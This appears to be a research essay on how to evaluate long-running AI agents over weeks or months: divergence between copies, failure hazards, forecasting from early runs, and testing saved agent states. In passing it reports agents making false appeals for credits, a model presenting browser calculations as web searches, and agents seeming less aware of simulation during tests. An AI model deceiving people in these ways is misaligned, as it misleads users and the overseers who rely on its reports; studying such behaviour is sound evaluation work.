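### Twelve weeks with six agents

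*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a measurement over months. The team, which includes all three researchers from the grid experiment, ran six agents for about twelve weeks with long-term memories, internet access and limited budgets. Two agents, sami and uro, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another two, liv and ne, ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The remaining two each ran on a model no other agent used.

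The researchers measured how easily they could tell the agents apart by the content of their writing. For text that agents wrote without being prompted by a message, the score was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and then levelled off well above its starting point. For the agents' shared chat, it stayed near zero throughout. As on the grid, agents that seemed alike in conversation differed in what they wrote for themselves, so an operator who read only the group chat would have missed the divergence.

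The formula predicts this rise and levelling off when φ is below 1, but there are other explanations. In late April the researchers removed instructions that described the agents as assistants without goals of their own, and in May they introduced a daily allowance of $15. The score can also rise when each agent writes about a narrower range of subjects, even if the agents' average subjects move no further apart. The score also pools all six agents, so it doesn't show how far apart two agents on the same model moved.

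Sami and uro did take up different work. Sami wrote essays and sold a book of them for $5, while uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. But they joined at different times and could read each other's messages, so uro may have chosen music partly because sami was already writing. Masumori and colleagues could learn more from the existing records by calculating the score for sami and uro alone, and then for liv and ne alone.

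No study has yet started several copies from the same saved state, with the same job but separate memories and no way to read one another's words, and measured the distance between them over months. The value of φ and the frequency of jumps are therefore unknown for any deployed agent. It is also unknown whether differences between copies would survive a change of model.

Alisch and colleagues already have the data for a short version of this test, although their agents talked to one another. They saved every agent's state at each checkpoint in all ten worlds. Comparing each persona with its nine counterparts at every checkpoint would show whether the differences between them were still growing when the runs ended.

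## What a short run can and cannot detect

Few research groups can run several copies of an agent for three months. Whether short runs could replace such long ones depends mainly on whether an agent's risk of failure changes as its history grows.

### Sixty days of running

Suppose an agent fails once in 30 days on average, and its risk is the same every day, whatever has happened to it before. The chance of seeing at least one failure in t days of running is

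1 − e^(−t/30)

A two-day run has a 6% chance of detecting a failure, ten independent two-day runs have a 49% chance, and one 60-day run has an 86% chance. Thirty two-day runs also have an 86% chance because they add up to 60 days, and an operator could finish them in two days by running them in parallel.

Now suppose the failure can begin only after 20 days of accumulated history, perhaps because the agent's notes first have to fill up with some kind of error. After that it occurs at the same rate as before. No number of two-day runs will show it:

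| How 60 days of running are divided | Chance of a failure, constant rate | Chance of a failure that can begin only after day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 runs of 2 days | 86% | 0% |
| 3 runs of 20 days | 86% | 0% |
| 2 runs of 30 days | 86% | 49% |
| 1 run of 60 days | 86% | 74% |

If thirty two-day runs pass without a failure, the agent probably doesn't fail once a month from the start, though ruling that out with 95% confidence would take about 90 days in total without a failure. The operator learns nothing from these runs about failures that start only after an agent has been running for more than two days.

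A late first appearance doesn't prove that a failure needed a long history. The Gemini radio agent first used its catchphrase 27 days after launch, but an event with a constant average rate of one per 30 days has a 41% chance of not occurring in the first 27 days. Ten stations that all went three weeks without a catchphrase would be much better evidence of a delay, since at that same rate this would happen only about once in a thousand times.

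### Does the risk stay constant?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that success rates roughly do have a half-life, at least within a task. He used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, defined as the time a person would need. If every minute of a task carries the same risk, doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time, and getting through the first day would not make the second any safer. The data fitted this loosely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks, which implies an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks, but METR estimated that it reached 80% on 15-minute tasks.

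By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind and concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. If so, short runs would make long ones look more dangerous than they are. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's success curves can't establish that the risk falls, because they compare different tasks.

Suppose agents make 100 attempts at hard tasks, where 50% of the remaining attempts fail each hour, and 100 at easy tasks, where 5% do. About 28% of all the attempts fail in the first hour. By the third hour, most of the hard attempts have already ended, and only about 15% of the remaining attempts fail during that hour. The overall failure rate has almost halved, although neither kind of task became safer. Similarly, deployed agents that are still running after some months may look dependable to an operator because someone has shut down the others, as AI Digest did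 with o3.

Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once. With a constant risk, two attempts at one-hour tasks should both succeed about as often as a single attempt at a two-hour task does. If the risk rises during a task, the two-hour attempt should do worse. In Zhao's model,

chance that two runs of length t both succeed = chance that one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds

The risk is constant if k = 1 and rises if k is above 1. If k = 2, two one-hour runs are only as demanding as one 1.4-hour run.

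Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising risk. In the newer data, nine of ten leading models gave the same result, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. Runs launched together can fail together, which makes the risk appear to rise, so Zhao checked runs from separate batches where possible. Even then, the risk may appear to rise only because long tasks are harder per minute. Settling this would require observing the same task at several lengths.

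Other measurements have the same problem. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 attempts by ten models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long. If the risk of failure had stayed constant throughout a task, it would have succeeded on 33% of the longer ones. But GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of the short tasks and 25% of the longest. Errors had little time to accumulate by then, so the longest tasks were probably harder from the start.

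*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the risk of failure accelerates, yet projects a success rate of 42% for eight-step tasks and 24% for hundred-step tasks. On those figures, most failures come in the first eight steps. None of these studies followed agents with months of notes, and the risk for those agents could change differently.

### Twenty-five agents in one town

Smallville had 25 agents, but it was one run, so the thirteen agents who knew about the Valentine's Day party at the end are not thirteen separate tests of whether news spreads. Their knowledge all came from Isabella. If she had forgotten to mention the party in the first few hours, the number who knew might have been one.

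Statisticians have a formula for this. If the outcomes of any two agents in a town have a correlation of ρ, then n agents carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the outcomes of 25 agents have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as seven independent agents, and with a correlation of 0.5, about as much as two. The ten deaths in Emergence World's Grok town occurred within days of one another in a shared economy, so they are much closer to one independent event than to ten. Having more agents doesn't help answer questions about the town itself, such as whether it survives, because there is only one town.

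Alisch and colleagues therefore used the world as the unit of analysis for most tests. They compared ten values, one from each world, although there were 500 agents in total. With Llama 4 Scout, this kept them from reporting an effect that looked strong in the first world but was absent on average across the ten.

### Forecasts from the first week

A failure that appears late might still show early signs. Akkil and colleagues write that the outcomes of their five towns were essentially fixed within the first week, and that predicting them early looks "tractable".

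The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because two of the towns had died out by the end of that week, leaving no later outcomes to predict. Each town also ran on a different model or mix of models, so a forecaster who knew that Grok towns collapse could have predicted the result without watching the run. Early signs that only reveal which model is running would not improve that prediction. The Claude town was peaceful in its first week and remained so, but the false appeals for credits came later.

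The Gemini radio station, by contrast, was arguably the best of the four in its first week, but by February it was broadcasting from a template. Andon Labs had changed the model after the first week, so part of a forecast based on that week would have failed for a reason that the broadcasts could not have shown.

Some early signals fade within hours. Alisch and colleagues predicted what an agent would do next from the emotions and traits expressed in its reasoning. After they removed each agent's habits from the data, the signal lost half its strength every 1 to 1.5 hours. With the habits left in, predictions of whether an agent would contact old partners, new ones or nobody correlated at 0.65 with what it did an hour later and at 0.28 with what it did six hours later. A forecast for next month would have to rely on the agent's habits, and would hold only as long as those habits did.

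A fair test would start perhaps twenty runs of the same model. After a week, the forecasters would record a probability for each outcome at day 60, with no changes allowed afterwards. Only outcomes still undecided at that point would count. The forecasts would have to be more accurate than two simple guesses, one that every run will end up like the average for its model and the other that every agent will carry on as it is.

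OpenAI has run a similar test, but on new models rather than ageing agents. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the opening parts of real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how common each would be after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real figures, which they had held back, but they had updated the method after the model's release.

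Over several releases, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes. But for GPT-5.4, they did about as well overall as a guess that nothing would change, and beat that guess in only 11 of 20 categories. The worst error was for a behavior in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. It happened 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations, 21 times as often as forecast. The forecast was wrong mainly because the test set-up differed from the real one.

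Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. The company changed its instructions to the models during those periods too, so the models may not have caused the variation. Still, the first week of a deployment may be a poor guide to the tenth even if the model stays the same.

### Testing copies of an old agent

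If an operator has saved an agent's state, a short run can test the effects of a long history, as in the experiment suggested for the Grok station. The operator gives the same tests to copies of an old agent and to fresh copies, and any difference beyond chance comes from the history.

Copying an agent partway through a run can save a lot of time. In the example with the 20-day delay, an operator could run one agent for 20 days and then run 20 copies of it for two days each. This takes the same 60 days of total running as the single long run and has the same 74% chance of showing the failure, but it finishes in 22 days. However, the copies all share one history. If only one history in three leads to the failure, the chance drops to 25%, and the operator would need more long runs, not just more copies, to raise it above 33%.

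Alisch and colleagues used this method at eleven checkpoints. Their software archived each agent's persona, memory, conversation history and settings, then rebuilt the agent outside the running world and tested this copy for about an hour while the original continued undisturbed. Testing the live agent would have added the questions to its memory and so changed the history being measured.

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested agents' memories at ten checkpoints over 50 generated sessions. The agents could read their memories during a test but not change them. One memory system kept the full text of every session and searched it for relevant passages. Between sessions 8 and 50, two GPT models using this system lost 37 percentage points of accuracy on facts that had never changed. The facts were still stored, but similar ones had crowded them out of the search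 results. The agent using the older model rarely said it didn't know and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else.

Agents also did worse when they needed a fact for a task, such as writing an email to "my gym", than when someone asked for it directly. An examiner who only asks old copies direct questions will therefore overestimate how well they use facts in tasks. The 50 sessions came to about 122,000 tokens, which is less new text than the radio agent takes in during one day under the earlier assumptions. Months of real work could do more damage.

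Andon Labs applies the method to real businesses. Petersson calls its difficulty the N = 1 problem. When the Gemini station played a Nazi marching song on request, this showed that it could happen but not how often. His team copied a station's real history, continued it in simulation and repeated the request 25 times for each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, but with only 25 trials per model, the true rate for either could still be as high as 11%.

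These trials compare models given the same history, so they don't show what the history contributed. That would take a second set of trials without it. They may not reflect the original incident either, since the station was running on Gemini 3.1 Pro in May. Petersson reports that agents with a real history seem less aware of being in a simulation, especially in the first few turns. That favours short tests, because the agent has less time to notice the simulated part.

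### What the saved state leaves out

Some of an agent's situation is stored outside the agent. When Alisch and colleagues swapped the histories of Leonard and Jacquelynn, Leonard's account still followed Mary on the simulated network. With Jacquelynn's history, it kept receiving Mary's posts and sent her 272 messages, although Mary had stopped writing to it. The platform stored the follow, and Mary's view of Leonard was in her own memory. Similarly, a copy of a shop agent doesn't include the memories of its customers and suppliers.

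Tools raise a similar difficulty. A copied programming agent might try to send a message or change a live database, which the tester can't allow. Williams and colleagues had another model write the tools' replies instead. When a third model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the model simulating the tools could consult the original run, the code as it stood that day, past tool replies and read-only network services. The test used OpenAI employees' coding work, where much of the outside state is code that someone can copy, and a sponsor who is still deciding whether to reply would be harder to reconstruct.

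The copy also needs the same model, which its developer may have withdrawn. An agent that broke down and was removed in its second week leaves no three-month state to test, so an operator who tests only three-month states will get results that are too favourable.

### What short studies do better

Alisch and colleagues could have spent their 700 hours on one world lasting about 29 days instead of ten shorter ones. They would have learned whether its lasting pairs were still in touch after four weeks, but they could not have told which results were due to chance. Their ten worlds also all used the same model, whereas the radio stations and the AI Village each ran only once, and their models, harness or rules changed during the run.

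Repeating a simulation doesn't by itself make it informative about anything outside it. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed how researchers check simulated societies of language-model agents. Researchers often relied on whether the results looked plausible, or on outcomes only loosely connected to the process the simulation was supposed to explain. Smallville's ranking of interviews by believability is a test of plausibility.

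Researchers have run simulations with simple rule-following agents since the 1970s, but later researchers could almost never reproduce them, and some published findings turned out to be the result of software bugs. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make matters worse, because their output varies from run to run and nobody can say exactly why a given input produces it. Language models are also trained on the scientific literature, so if agents in a new town spread the news of a party, they may be reproducing accounts of Smallville from the training data.

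Their review concerns simulations of human society. Predicting a deployed agent from a short run is easier in one respect, because the same model and harness can run in both places and nobody has to show that the agents resemble people. But someone still has to compare the short run with what the deployed agent later does. For the vending businesses, that comparison showed that the early simulation had missed the main failure in the office.

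### Do deployed agents keep long memories?

This would matter less if operators regularly wiped their agents' memories. A programming agent that starts afresh every morning does a series of short runs, so short tests would suit it well.

Accounts of engineering practice partly support this objection. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a popular design in which a simple script restarts the agent for each task. The agent remembers nothing between tasks and reads a task list, a progress file and a file of rules from disk. For very long jobs, Anthropic's engineers found that summaries were not enough, so their harness ends the session and builds a new one from a handoff file. Osmani distinguishes agents that do this kind of long-running work from agents that keep an identity between tasks and learn their users' preferences. Google now sells a memory service for the second kind.

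However, a handoff file is also memory, and it can carry a mistaken belief into the next session just as a summary can. A rules file that grows for a year contains a year of history. Osmani warns that long-running agents' goals and procedures can drift, but doesn't say how often this happens or how many agents keep their notes for months.

An agent can also keep its history through a model upgrade. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30 in some runs and left it in place in otherwise identical ones. The replacement had almost no effect on memory systems that stored the original text, but its effect varied widely where the model kept rewriting the memory. In the worst case, the share of stored facts still in memory at the end was 64 percentage points lower than without the replacement, while in another it was 21 points higher. A company that tests a new model only with an empty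 memory would miss both effects. It could find them in an afternoon by giving the new model a copy of the old agent's notes.

### Separating age from everything else

Suppose a company wants to know whether three months of work change its customer support agent. It could start five copies at the beginning of each month from January through April, all with the same model, instructions and tools. It would assign each new customer to a copy at random and prevent the copies from reading each other's notes.

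During the first week of April, all twenty copies of the agent face the same mix of customers. Five copies have three months of history, five have two months, five have one month and five have none. A product recall that week would affect the copies with no history too, so it couldn't explain why the oldest ones behave differently. Differences among copies of the same age show how much agents vary for reasons other than age.

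To separate age from the model version, the company would save every copy's state before an upgrade, then test the saved and fresh copies with both models. The error rates below are invented:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy | 10% | 6% |
| Copy with three months of notes | 18% | 15% |

The notes added eight percentage points to the error rate with the old model and nine with the new one. The live agent's error rate rose only from 10% in January to 15% after the upgrade, because the upgrade offset some of the damage. Someone who watched only the live agent might conclude that three months of work had added just five points.

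To test the effect of the task, the company could have a second set of copies handle invoices for the same three months, then give both sets the same tests. If only the support copies had changed, the cause would be something about support work rather than age in general. The company could also give some fresh copies three months of notes from the invoice agents. If these copies did as badly on support questions as the old support agents, the amount of text would be the likely cause, and a shorter memory might fix it.

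The January copies could also be used for the test of early prediction. After the copies' first week, someone would predict in writing how each one will behave in April, and nobody would open the predictions until then.
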